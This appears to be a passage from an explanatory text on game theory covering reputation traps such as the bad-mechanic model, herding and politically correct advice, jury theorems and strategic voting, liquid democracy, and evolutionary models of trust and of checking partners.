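A mechanic serves one new customer after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The customer gets u from the right repair, −w from the wrong one, and 0 if she stays away. Let u = 1 and w = 2, so a repair chosen without regard to the car's needs gives her −0.5 on average. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers see his past repairs but not whether the cars needed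 them.

Suppose 1 percent of mechanics are bad and good ones always do the right repair. A single tune-up proves that a mechanic is good. A bad mechanic is twice as likely as a good one to replace the engine, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. A customer gains from hiring him as long as the probability that he is bad is at most two thirds. If he replaces the engine in each of his first seven jobs, that probability is 56 percent. After an eighth replacement it would be 72 percent, and nobody would hire him again.

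The eighth customer now brings in a car that needs an engine. If the good mechanic replaces it, he gets u now and nothing afterwards. If he does a tune-up, he loses w now, but he proves that he is good and gets u from every later customer. Let δ be his patience, meaning that each customer counts δ times as much to him as the one before. The later customers are together worth δu/(1 − δ), so he prefers the needless tune-up when

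−w + δu/(1 − δ) > u

which means

δ > δ* = (u + w)/(2u + w)

With u = 1 and w = 2, the cutoff is 0.75. At that point, the later customers are worth 3 to him, which equals what he gives up by taking a loss of 2 instead of a gain of 1.

The eighth customer can work this out. If the mechanic is good, he will do a tune-up whatever her car needs, and if he is bad, he will replace the engine whatever it needs. She loses 0.5 on average either way, so she stays away however sure she is that he is good. Seven engine replacements in a row would therefore end his business. A good mechanic who has replaced six engines in a row then faces the same choice with the seventh customer, so she stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic.

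A less patient mechanic would do better. If δ is below 0.75, a good mechanic does the right repair every time, and he loses his business only if the first eight cars all need engines, a 1 in 256 chance.

Wolitzky's proof also covers mechanics who vary their conduct. Suppose customers stop hiring the mechanic once their suspicion passes some limit. Just below that limit, he must do the right repair often enough to be worth hiring, so replacing an engine would be evidence against him and would push suspicion over the limit. He would then rather do a tune-up even when the car needs a new engine, so he would not be worth hiring. The limit must therefore be zero. The result also holds when the bad mechanic acts strategically and profits from selling engines.

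The proof assumes that customers always hire a mechanic whom they know to be good. Without that assumption, there are equilibria in which some customers hire him, but a good mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

The good mechanic in this model wants to be honest, is skilled, and judges the odds correctly. He protects himself because the correct repair would look bad on his record, not because he especially fears loss, as the defensive player in the trust game does.

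### When the result holds

The same logic applies well beyond garages. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, prove it for a wide class of games and suggest doctors and stockbrokers as examples. Their result requires that customers be free to stay away and that, while they do, the expert cannot show how he would have behaved. Every action that would attract customers must have some chance of producing a record typical of a bad expert, and the expert must have another action that makes such a record less likely but that customers do not want. Finally, either having no customers must be the worst outcome for him, or his record must show only two kinds of result.

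Reports on whether earlier repairs worked do not remove the problem if they contain some error, because a good mechanic can still have a run of bad-looking results. Ely and colleagues note, however, that their theorem only weakly limits the expert's payoff when customers can observe his conduct almost perfectly.

Letting the mechanic give money away can solve the problem. If the gift is large enough to attract customers whatever repair he does, a good mechanic can pay it at the start, show that he is not the bad type, and work honestly from then on. Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can also be avoided if the customers, like the mechanic, have a long-run interest in the relationship.

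In the 20-round trust game, a small share of honest partners was enough to sustain trust. The mechanic's market needs many more. Suppose that some mechanics are unconditionally honest and do the right repair even if it ruins them. If everyone else did repairs without regard to need, a customer would still gain from hiring when the unconditionally honest share was above

(w − u)/(w + u)

which is one third in the example. Above that share, customers always come, and a patient good mechanic does well. He can do one needless tune-up at the start, which proves that he is good, and be honest from then on.

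With smaller shares, the outcome depends on how many mechanics are bad. For these payoffs, the theorem of Ely and colleagues guarantees the bad result whenever the share of unconditionally honest mechanics is at most one sixth of the share of bad mechanics raised to the power 0.72.

| Bad mechanics | Unconditionally honest mechanics who are still too few to help | Ratio of honest to bad |
|---|---|---|
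| 1 in 100 | 0.6 in 100 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 in 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 1 in a million | 7.9 in a million | 7.9 |

The theorem does not settle what happens between these figures and one third. When both kinds are rare, having far more honest than bad mechanics does not help, because an ordinary good mechanic who is one engine replacement away from losing his customers still wants to prove that he is not bad.

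### Wanting to look able

The mechanic's customers doubted his motives, but in many careers the doubt is about ability, and the person being judged may share it. In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns, which Wolitzky also describes, a worker's output each year is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. Nobody, including the worker, knows his ability. Employers see only his output and pay him what they expect him to produce.

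The worker makes an effort because higher output makes him look more able. If luck varies as much as employers think ability does, one extra unit of output in the first year raises the second year's wage by half a unit, the third year's by a third of a unit, and so on. An extra unit in the tenth year raises the next wage by only an eleventh of a unit, because employers already know him well. Effort therefore declines over a career unless ability itself keeps changing. Employers know how much effort to expect and subtract it when they judge ability, so it doesn't mislead them. The worker still has to make that effort, because employers would take lower output as a sign of lower ability.

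What customers can observe also affects when a firm invests in quality. In a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn that Wolitzky describes, a firm's current quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn only from breakthroughs that prove quality is high, firms invest while their reputation is low and stop once it is high. If customers learn only from breakdowns that prove quality is low, firms invest to protect a good reputation and stop once it is bad.

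Effort at least helps the employer, but advisers who want to look able may instead withhold information. In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments to protect their standing in the labour market. To see why, suppose that in the boiler example the engineer who may be guessing does not know herself whether she is good. Managers who start out 70 percent sure that she is good become 81 percent sure if she proves right and 32 percent if she proves wrong.

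Suppose that 85 percent of boilers of this kind need only a repair, but an inspector's findings point to replacement. Her findings are right 78 percent of the time on average, so the chance that this boiler needs replacing is now 38 percent. If the managers take her at her word, she can expect them to put the chance that she is competent at 51 percent if she says "replace" and 62 percent if she says "repair". She therefore says "repair", and would have said so whatever she found. Managers who understand this learn nothing from her report, although a 38 percent risk might have justified paying for a second inspection. She will reliably report her findings only if neither answer is more than 78 percent likely before the inspection.

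An earlier adviser's report can raise the probability past that limit. If 60 percent of boilers need replacing, the first engineer reports what she finds. If she says "replace", the probability that the boiler needs replacing rises to 84 percent. A second engineer who has heard her will then say "replace" whatever he finds, so his agreement gives the managers no new information.

In the boiler example, such herding can occur even if the engineers' errors are independent, unless the starting odds are exactly 50 percent. Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding of this kind always required able managers to make the same mistakes as one another, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, show that this is true only in that special case.

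### Wanting to look unbiased

An adviser who wants to look competent leans towards the expected answer, but one who wants to look honest leans away from whatever a biased adviser would say. In the boiler example, an engineer who may be paid to say "replace" looks slightly more suspect after saying it, even when that answer proves right, while saying "repair" clears her completely. Morris (2001) builds a model on this effect in *Political Correctness*. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

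In Morris's model, an adviser who is either good or biased meets a decision maker twice. A good adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, and she cares about her reputation only because she wants him to believe her next time. Morris proves that in any equilibrium where the first piece of advice carries information, both kinds of adviser improve their reputation by avoiding the answer that a biased adviser prefers, whatever the facts turn out to be. If the second decision is sufficiently more important than the first, the first piece of advice carries no information.

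Suppose that in the boiler example the managers choose how far to renovate on a scale from 0 to 1, their loss is the square of the error, and a biased engineer always says "replace". An honest engineer who finds that the boiler needs replacing will say so unless the second decision is about 26 times as important as the first. Morris observes that reputation distorts advice most when the present decision matters least. An expert might therefore be frank about a major project and evasive about a string of small ones.

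If an honest adviser says "repair" more often than she should in order to look honest, the managers pay less attention to "repair". Saying it falsely then does less damage, which makes it more tempting. "Replace" also becomes stronger evidence of bias, so a biased adviser has less reason to say it. Eventually both kinds of adviser give the same answers, and the managers can't use the advice to tell them apart.

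A decision maker can still benefit from keeping track of advisers' reputations. Biased advisers may restrain themselves to protect theirs, and he may learn whom to trust. Morris finds that either gain may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the parameters of the model. Honest advice could survive if the adviser always knew the truth, or could prove afterwards what she had seen, because the decision maker could then treat any error as proof of bias. It could also survive if biased advisers were equally likely to lean either way and had only two possible answers to give. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations.

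### Sellers who can afford to be honest

Reputation can also make honesty and ability support each other. *Seller Reputation and Trust in Pre-Trade Communication* (Jullien and Park, 2011) models an online market in which some sellers are better than others at finding good items. A seller sees whether each item is good or bad and describes it to buyers, who pay what they expect it to be worth. After delivery, the buyer reports publicly and accurately whether the item was good, so later buyers know whether the description was true.

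All sellers in this model want high prices and none is honest by nature, but able sellers lose less by being honest. If 90 percent of an able seller's items are good and only 50 percent of a less able seller's are, the able seller has to admit a defect in one sale in ten and the less able seller in five. Jullien and Park show that there is exactly one equilibrium in which able sellers always tell the truth. In it, less able sellers sometimes describe bad items as good, and a buyer's report eventually exposes them.

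In this equilibrium, every true description improves the seller's reputation, even an admission that the item is bad. In the example, this is possible only if less able sellers lie about more than 80 percent of their bad items. Otherwise they would admit to bad items more often than able sellers do, and an admission would hurt a seller's reputation. The mechanic could not benefit in this way from an honest but unwelcome report, because his customers could not compare it with what the car needed. Sellers in the online market also always have buyers, since a poor reputation lowers the price instead of ending trade.

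If buyers knew how able a seller was, his descriptions would carry no information, because he would have no reputation to protect by telling the truth. But a very small difference in ability between sellers is enough to make descriptions credible if the sellers are patient. The more patient low-ability sellers are, the less often they lie, so each description is more reliable but buyers take longer to identify the able sellers. There is also always an equilibrium in which buyers ignore descriptions.

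Jullien and Park suggest that rating systems should record whether a seller described an item accurately as well as whether the item was good. In their model, when sellers can abandon a bad record and return under a new name, less able sellers lie more often at every level of reputation, and items described as good sell for less. Genuine newcomers start with a worse reputation, because buyers cannot tell them from cheats who have started again. But able newcomers build their reputations faster, because less able sellers admit fewer defects, which makes admitting one stronger evidence of ability.

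## Group decisions when members differ in competence

A firm that doubts one engineer can ask several and follow the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives conditions under which this helps. It assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each member independently votes for the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is more reliable than any single member, and its reliability approaches 100 percent as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 68 percent of the time in a group of 5 and 98 percent in a group of 101. If p is below one half, adding members makes the majority less reliable.

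Large groups seldom meet the condition about errors. Suppose each member copies the same opinion leader with probability k and otherwise uses her own judgement, which is right 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, a member votes correctly with probability 0.6(1 − k), which is below one half if k exceeds one sixth. The majority of a very large group then almost always votes with the leader, so the group is no more reliable than the leader. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) starts from a version of the theorem that allows for such leaders, unequal members and more than two options. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable does not depend on unjustified assumptions, but the conclusion that huge groups are infallible does.

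### Weighting votes by skill

Suppose one member of a committee of five is right 90 percent of the time, the other four are each right 60 percent of the time, and all five judge independently. If the expert is right, the majority is right when at least two of the others are, which happens 82 percent of the time. If the expert is wrong, at least three of the others must be right, which happens 48 percent of the time. The majority is therefore right 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 79 percent of the time. This is better than the average member, who is right 66 percent of the time, but worse than the expert.

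The best rule gives each member a weight of

log(p/(1 − p))

and chooses the option with more total weight, if both options are equally likely at the start and errors are independent. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The logarithm appears because independent opinions multiply the odds. The expert's opinion multiplies them by 9 and each of the others' by 1.5. Four others who agree multiply them by only about 5, so the expert should decide alone, and the group is right 90 percent of the time. Six such members who agreed would outweigh her. A member who is right half the time has no weight, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight.

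The less able members therefore help the group most by deferring, provided they have identified the right person. Deferring beats a simple majority only if the supposed expert is right more than 73 percent of the time. If she might be guessing, the others need to be at least 57 percent sure that she is a real expert. If she might be biased, they need to discount only the votes that suit her interest, as with the boiler engineer.

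Many committees give each member one vote. Less competent members can still defer to the more competent ones by abstaining, with a coin toss to settle ties, but they have to abstain together.

| Less able members who abstain | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6% |
| One | 75.6% |
| Two | 79.2% |
| Three | 75.0% |
| All four | 90.0% |

All four voting and all four abstaining are both equilibria, because in either case none of the four gains by switching alone, much as with universal commitment and universal withdrawal in the joint project.

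Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, describe a subtler form of deference, in which weaker members give up only part of their influence. Three members of their committee are right 80 percent of the time and two are right 65 percent of the time, and "yes" is correct in 60 percent of cases. A simple majority is right 89.0 percent of the time. If one weaker member always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel and accuracy rises to 89.6 percent. If each weaker member instead votes yes when she believes yes is correct and abstains otherwise, with ties counting as "no", accuracy reaches 90.2 percent, the highest any rule can achieve. Abstaining instead of voting no in effect gives each of them half a vote, which is close to the weight that suits her skill.

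### Why an honest vote can be a mistake

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that under the optimal weights, no member can improve the result by voting against her own opinion. Under other rules she sometimes can, even if every member wants the same outcome. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that the classical theorem had assumed honest voting. A vote changes the result only when the other votes leave it undecided, so a member should vote as though they do. From that assumption she can infer something about what the others have seen.

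Suppose that option A is correct 70 percent of the time, and that each of 101 members has private evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. If all vote honestly, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. But the vote of a member whose evidence favours B matters only if the others split 50 to 50, in which case their evidence cancels out. This leaves the starting odds of 7 to 3 for A, which her own evidence reduces to about 3 to 2, so she should vote for A. If everybody voted for A for this reason, the group would be right only 70 percent of the time. This is an equilibrium, because no single member could change the result.

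The damage is much smaller in another equilibrium, where members whose evidence favours B vote for A only about 1 percent of the time. A tie is then slightly more likely when B is correct, which is enough to offset the starting odds, and the group is still right about 98 percent of the time. If the rule is changed so that B needs at least 52 of the 101 votes, everyone can vote honestly in equilibrium. Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, find that honest voting returns in large electorates when some voters receive no evidence for either side. Those voters can cast the offsetting votes, so the others can follow their evidence.

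Researchers in this field call a member naive if she always votes as her own evidence suggests, whereas in earlier sections the word described someone who takes others at their word. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that the best number of votes to require is the same whether none, some or all members vote strategically rather than naively. Their proof covers evidence that simply points one way or the other, and they give an example with degrees of confidence in which the result fails.

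### Abstaining so that others can decide

In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million of them voted on a constitutional amendment that stood first on the ballot. The effort of going to the polls cannot explain this, because those who skipped the amendment were already there. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) offers an explanation based on what voters know.

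In their main example, the status quo is better than the alternative with probability 0.9. At least one voter knows which is better, but nobody knows how many do. Suppose all the uninformed voters but one abstain. If two or more voters are informed, the last uninformed voter cannot change the result. If only one is informed, she can change the result only by voting against him, which creates a tie that a coin toss settles. In that case, voting for the status quo lowers the chance of the right result by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, and voting for the alternative lowers it by 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 points. She therefore does best to abstain, although voting is free and she is 90 percent sure which option is better.

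Partisans, who back one side whatever the facts, change her calculation. Suppose that 36 percent of voters always back the first candidate, 28 percent always back the second, and 36 percent are independents, of whom one in ten is informed. If every uninformed independent abstained, the first candidate would win even when the second was better. In equilibrium in a large electorate, some of them therefore vote for the second candidate, just enough to cancel his deficit of 8 points. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two groups of partisans, i the share of independents and q the informed share of independents, the share of the electorate that abstains is

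i(1 − q) − |p₀ − p₁|

or about 24 percent here. The informed 4 percent then decide the election, and the better candidate wins by about 5 points. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that in very large electorates the winner is almost always the candidate whom fully informed voters would have chosen.

These partisans favour one candidate whatever the facts, and the other voters agree on what makes a candidate better. When two groups of voters would instead choose opposite candidates given the same facts, Kim and Fey (2005) find equilibria in which a minority's preferred candidate almost surely wins in one state of the world, leaving up to two thirds of voters dissatisfied.

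Uninformed voters who abstain leave the decision to the informed without having to identify them, but they must still trust the informed voters' motives. Suppose the first example has exactly one informed voter, and the alternative's backers may be paying her. If the uninformed outvote her in favor of the status quo, the result is right 90 percent of the time. If they abstain, it is always right when she is honest but right only 10 percent of the time when she is not. They should abstain only if they are at least 89 percent sure she is honest.

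In practice, knowledge varies by degrees. McMurray (2009), in *Information and Voting*, finds that the least informed abstain but that a substantial share of the electorate keeps voting, however many experts there are. Suppose voters' accuracy is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent and the two options are equally likely to be right. In a very large electorate, people who are right less than about 71 percent of the time then abstain, and the remaining 59 percent of the electorate votes. The opinion of someone who is right 65 percent of the time still has value, but a full vote would give it too much weight.

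### Requiring unanimity

Juries in criminal trials often have to be unanimous to convict, on the theory that this protects the innocent. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) gives an example with three jurors who each have private evidence that is right 80 percent of the time. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and each juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above 70 percent. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence knows that her vote matters only if both others vote to convict. If they vote honestly, two of the three pieces of evidence then point to guilt, which makes it 80 percent likely, so she votes to convict. Under majority rule, her vote matters only if the others disagree with each other, so she can vote honestly.

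In a 1998 paper, Feddersen and Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to larger juries. For 12 jurors who have evidence of equal quality and require a 90 percent probability of guilt to convict, the equilibrium error rates are as follows.

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 12 | 0.7% | 65% |

Under unanimity, jurors whose evidence suggests innocence vote to convict 58 percent of the time. In larger juries, each juror is even more willing to convict, and the rate of wrongful conviction rises towards 0.8 percent. If all 12 jurors voted honestly, the jury would convict only about four in a billion innocent defendants, but it would acquit 93 percent of the guilty. Strategic voting is better by the jurors' own standard because it convicts many more of the guilty, but it defeats the unanimity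 rule's purpose of protecting the innocent.

The result assumes that jurors know how reliable the evidence is, share one standard of proof, do not talk before they vote, and acquit whenever they disagree. In many real courts, disagreement leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial. A juror's vote can then matter when all the others want to acquit as well as when all want to convict, so the fact that it matters is no longer strong evidence of guilt. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that honest voting can then be an equilibrium, and that in such an equilibrium unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. However, if 12 jurors vote honestly under this rule and their evidence is right 80 percent of the time, 93 percent of trials would end without a verdict, and a case would need about 15 trials on average.

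### Discussion before the vote

If all jurors have the same standard of proof, they can tell one another what they know, and the voting rule no longer matters. Jurors with different standards may have a reason to mislead one another.

Suppose three jurors have evidence that is right 80 percent of the time and must be unanimous to convict. Ann and Ben want to convict if guilt is more than 70 percent likely, and Carol only if it is more than 90 percent likely. If all three report honestly, Carol votes to convict only when all the evidence points to guilt. Ann's report therefore matters only when Ben's and Carol's evidence points to guilt. In that case guilt is 80 percent likely even if Ann's evidence suggests innocence, so she wants a conviction and says that her evidence points to guilt. Ben has the same reason to lie. In one equilibrium, Ann and Ben each misreport evidence of innocence a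 fifth of the time, and Carol still votes to convict when her evidence and both reports point to guilt. The jury then convicts 2.6 percent of innocent defendants, compared with 0.8 percent if everyone were honest.

Under majority rule, Carol would have a reason to hide evidence of guilt. If Ann and Ben believed her, her report would matter only when their own evidence conflicted. They would then convict if she reported evidence of guilt, although guilt would be only 80 percent likely, which is not enough for her. But Ann and Ben could be frank with each other. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) reports Feddersen's view that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than people have thought.

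Discussion can also end too soon. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) models jurors who deliberate and vote in rounds. In some cases, a large jury almost certainly favours one option in the first vote and the other in the second, when all the evidence is public. In other cases, nobody votes for the second option in the first vote, and deliberation stops.

Members who want to look competent create another difficulty when they speak in turn, because they repeat an answer that already looks likely, as the second boiler engineer did. Suppose five engineers with this motive, whose findings are right 78 percent of the time on average, report one after another on a boiler that is equally likely to need replacing or repair. If the first two agree, the rest will agree too, whatever they found. Five matching reports then make the answer 93 percent likely to be right, whereas five matching independent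 findings would make it 99.8 percent likely. The accuracy of the majority falls less. It is right 91 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent if all five wrote down their findings at once. By contrast, members who care only about the verdict may, in symmetrical settings, vote the same way whether they vote in turn or together, because each already votes as though her vote were decisive.

### Voters who ignore what others' votes reveal

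A common objection to this analysis is that few people ask what must be true if their vote is decisive. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled this kind of neglect in 2005 with a theory called cursed equilibrium. A fully cursed player correctly predicts how often others will take each action, but ignores how those actions depend on what the others know. A partly cursed player puts weight χ on this mistaken belief and 1 − χ on the correct one. When χ = 0, the theory reduces to ordinary Bayesian equilibrium.

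In the example with three jurors and a 70 percent standard, a fully cursed juror learns nothing from supposing that the other two vote to convict. If her evidence suggests innocence, she thinks guilt only 20 percent likely and votes to acquit. A partly cursed juror also votes honestly if the others do and χ exceeds one sixth. A modest degree of neglect is therefore enough to restore honest voting in this example, along with the protection that unanimity gives the innocent.

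The same neglect can lead an election to the wrong result. In the swing voter example, uninformed voters who are fully cursed vote for the status quo because it is 90 percent likely to be better. If they outnumber the informed voters, the status quo always wins, which is the wrong result 10 percent of the time. If they abstained, the result would always be right. Some laboratory subjects do behave strategically. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, some voted to convict against their own evidence, and in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), some abstained.

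### Delegated votes and unknown skill

Instead of abstaining, a member can hand her vote to someone she thinks knows better. In liquid democracy, which some political parties and blockchain organisations use, each voter either votes or delegates, and a delegate may pass the votes on. Delegation raises the average skill behind the votes but can make the result less reliable. If 100 members who are right 60 percent of the time all delegate to one who is right 70 percent of the time, the group's accuracy falls from 98 to 70 percent. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) adds that people often choose delegates before they know the circumstances of the decision, and that a delegate's average skill can then be a misleading guide.

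For example, the expert who is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right in 99 percent of ordinary cases and 54 percent of unusual ones, which make up a fifth of all cases. A simple majority of the committee of five is right in 66 percent of the unusual cases. If the other four members could learn which kind of case they faced before deciding whether to defer to the expert, and deferred only in ordinary cases, the group would be right 92 percent of the time instead of 90.

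Critics also worry about cycles, in which members delegate to one another and nobody casts the votes. In *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026) model delegation as a game under uncertainty and find that cycles arise naturally in equilibrium. They note that practitioners regard cycles as harmless and say that participants form them on purpose.

All these methods need some idea of who is competent. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) proposes giving members a short assessment on the issue and turning the results into voting weights within fixed limits. If members differ in skill and better ones get more weight, the average weighted vote leans further towards the correct answer than it does under equal weights. In a small group, this does not guarantee a more reliable decision, since giving all the weight to the 70 percent member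 also raises the average. The limits reduce that danger by preventing any one person from dominating. The assessment measures competence and not honesty, so a self-interested expert could earn a large weight and then vote for whatever benefits her.

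## Simulated populations: which types survive

Evolutionary game theory derives the mix of types that the models so far assumed. Players from a large population meet at random and play a game, the types that earn more become more common, and the new population plays again. The growth of a type can represent children inheriting it, people imitating successful neighbours, or firms driving out their rivals.

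In the basic trust game with r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, first movers earn more by trusting if more than half of partners are trustworthy. Suppose 60 percent are, nobody can tell which, everyone is first mover half the time, and each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings. First movers trust, so trustworthy partners earn 0.6 and untrustworthy ones earn 1. The trustworthy share falls to 51 percent in the next generation and 42 percent in the one after. First movers then stop trusting, everyone earns 0.3, and the mix stops changing. If a few first movers still trust by mistake, the trustworthy share keeps falling until no trustworthy players remain.

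A calculation like this shows which mixes of types can last, given the payoffs and the growth rule, but not how many trustworthy people there are now or what a particular person will do.

### Recognising trustworthy partners

These payoffs come from Güth and colleagues, who study what happens when some players can recognise a partner's type. Every player is trustworthy or untrustworthy as a partner, and informed or uninformed as a first mover. An informed player always identifies her partner's type, but she loses C from her payoff in every encounter. Because she moves first only half the time, she loses an average of 2C for each encounter in which she can use the information.

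Players choose rationally, given their traits, but only material earnings determine which traits spread. The inner penalty that stops a trustworthy player from exploiting a partner is not subtracted from her earnings.

When the trustworthy share q is below s/r, uninformed first movers trust nobody and earn s. An informed one also trusts the trustworthy, which gains her q(r − s) on average. When q is above s/r, uninformed first movers trust everybody. An informed one avoids the untrustworthy, which gains her (1 − q)s. Informed players therefore earn more than uninformed ones when

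2C/(r − s) < q < 1 − 2C/s

This range exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which requires

2C < (s/r)(r − s)

The right-hand side is the maximum value of the information, which occurs at q = s/r. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.3, it is 0.15. If C = 0.03, informed players do better than uninformed ones while the trustworthy share is between 20 and 80 percent. If C is above 0.075, they never do better and gradually disappear, and the trustworthy share then falls as it did when nobody could tell who was trustworthy.

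The success of trustworthy partners depends in turn on p, the share of informed players. When q is above s/r, a trustworthy partner always earns r. An untrustworthy one earns s from informed first movers, who refuse him, and 1 from the rest. Trustworthiness pays better when r > ps + (1 − p), or

p > (1 − r)/(1 − s)

which is 57 percent here. Both shares stay constant only if exactly 57 percent of players are informed and exactly 80 percent are trustworthy. At this rest point, players earn 0.54 on average, compared with 0.3 if nobody trusts.

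If the population starts anywhere in the region where uninformed players trust except at the rest point, it circles that point indefinitely without converging on it. Suppose it starts with 90 percent trustworthy and 57 percent informed, and both shares respond equally fast to differences in earnings.

| Trustworthy | Informed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | Few partners are worth avoiding, so informed players become rarer |
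| 80% | 51% | Most first movers trust blindly, so untrustworthy players become more common |
| 70% | 57% | Recognising them pays again, so informed players become more common |
| 80% | 64% | Untrustworthy players meet too many refusals, so trustworthy players become more common |

Honesty is rewarded when enough players can recognise trustworthy partners, but once most players are honest, that ability is no longer worth its cost, C. Lowering C moves the centre of the resulting cycle without ending it. If C falls to 0.01, the rest point has 93 percent trustworthy players and still 57 percent informed ones, much as cheaper inspections reduced cheating without changing the equilibrium checking rate.

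Informed players also help trustworthy players when being informed loses money. If only 10 percent of players are trustworthy, information costs more than it earns, but the few who have it trust only trustworthy partners. Those partners then earn more than untrustworthy players, and their share grows. Güth and colleagues suggest that people who hate being exploited, or who are just nosy, may play this role in a society. But the effect is fragile. If 1 percent of players are informed, untrustworthy players earn more than trustworthy ones as soon as about 0.8 percent of the uninformed trust by mistake.

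### Imperfect judgement of character

Real judgement of character is often wrong. Güth and colleagues extend the model to informed players who receive a signal that identifies a trustworthy partner with probability μ and an untrustworthy one with probability μ̄. The condition for informed players to prosper becomes

2C < (s/r)(r − s)(μ + μ̄ − 1)

The table applies their formulas to the same payoffs, with C = 0.03 and signals that are equally reliable for both types.

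| Reliability of the signal | Trustworthy share at which informed players do better | Informed at the rest point | Trustworthy at the rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% to 80% | 57% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% to 70% | 67% | 70% |
| 80% | 40% to 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 70% | None | – | – |

When people judge trustworthiness less accurately, the trustworthy share of the population falls, and more people must exercise judgement to sustain it. At 70 percent reliability, the signal is no longer worth its cost in any population, although it is still much more accurate than a coin toss.

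Mistaking trustworthy partners for untrustworthy ones lowers the share of trustworthy players more than the opposite error does. If 10 percent of untrustworthy partners pass as trustworthy and there are no other errors, 78 percent of players are trustworthy at the rest point. If 10 percent of trustworthy partners look untrustworthy instead, 73 percent are. Most partners are trustworthy near the rest point, so first movers mistake trustworthy partners for untrustworthy ones more often than the reverse.

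Imperfect signals also prevent trustworthiness from recovering once it is very low. If signals are 90 percent reliable and fewer than 10 percent of players are trustworthy, a partner with a favourable signal is still more likely than not to be untrustworthy. Informed players then refuse everyone, so trustworthy partners gain nothing from them.

### Looking at a partner's record

In Güth and colleagues' model, a partner either always honours trust or never does. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) uses the same payoffs but lets partners honour trust with any probability from 0 to 1. Some first movers always trust, some never do, and others give up some payoff to see a partner's last few decisions and trust only if the partner honoured trust in enough of them. Traits pass to the next generation with occasional random changes.

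If nobody can see partners' past decisions, most partners end up never honouring trust. If first movers can see one past decision, checking it is worthwhile only when random changes keep partners varied enough. If they can see two or more, the population can split into partners who never honour trust and partners who usually satisfy people who check but sometimes cheat. Both types do equally well, because the first profits more from people who trust blindly, while the second also profits from people who check.

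The split between types sustains itself because differences among partners make it worth giving up some payoff to look at their past decisions, and the people who look make it possible for different kinds of partner to do well. In some simulations the proportions settle down, and in others they cycle. McNamara and colleagues found that splits and cycles both became more common as first movers could see more of their partners' decisions. This offers one explanation for lasting differences in trustworthiness between people without assuming that some of them are making a mistake.

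### Trust as checking less

A person who deals repeatedly with the same partner can learn from experience instead of judging character in advance. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) define trust in such relationships as checking less often whether a partner has cooperated. This separates trust from cooperation, since a player can cooperate while checking every move. In the trust game, by contrast, relying on someone counts as trust whether or not the player checks later.

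Their players meet for 50 rounds on average and either cooperate or defect in each. Mutual cooperation brings each player 1 and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, and the cooperator gets S. Learning what the partner did costs ε per round. Players follow one of five strategies:

- Always cooperate, without checking.
- Always defect, without checking.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's previous move, which means checking every round.
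- Trust-based cooperation: play tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber his defections by θ, then cooperate and check only with probability p per round. If a check reveals a defection, return to tit-for-tat for good.
- Trust-based defection: cooperate until the same threshold, then always defect.

The first behaves like the naive player of earlier sections, and the second and the last behave like self-interested players. Tit-for-tat resembles the defensive player because it never stops guarding against exploitation.

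The two trust-based strategies come from Han, Perret and Powers (2020). *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* covers only the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 2 and S = −1. Its standard case has ε = 0.25, θ = 3 and p = 0.25. Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each, because checking takes a quarter of their gains, while two trust-based cooperators earn 46.3 each. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas at other checking rates.

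| Chance of a check per round, once trust is established | Trust-based cooperator's total with a partner of her own kind | Trust-based defector's total against her |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 46.3 | 10.3 |
| 4% | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| 2% | 49.0 | 63.6 |

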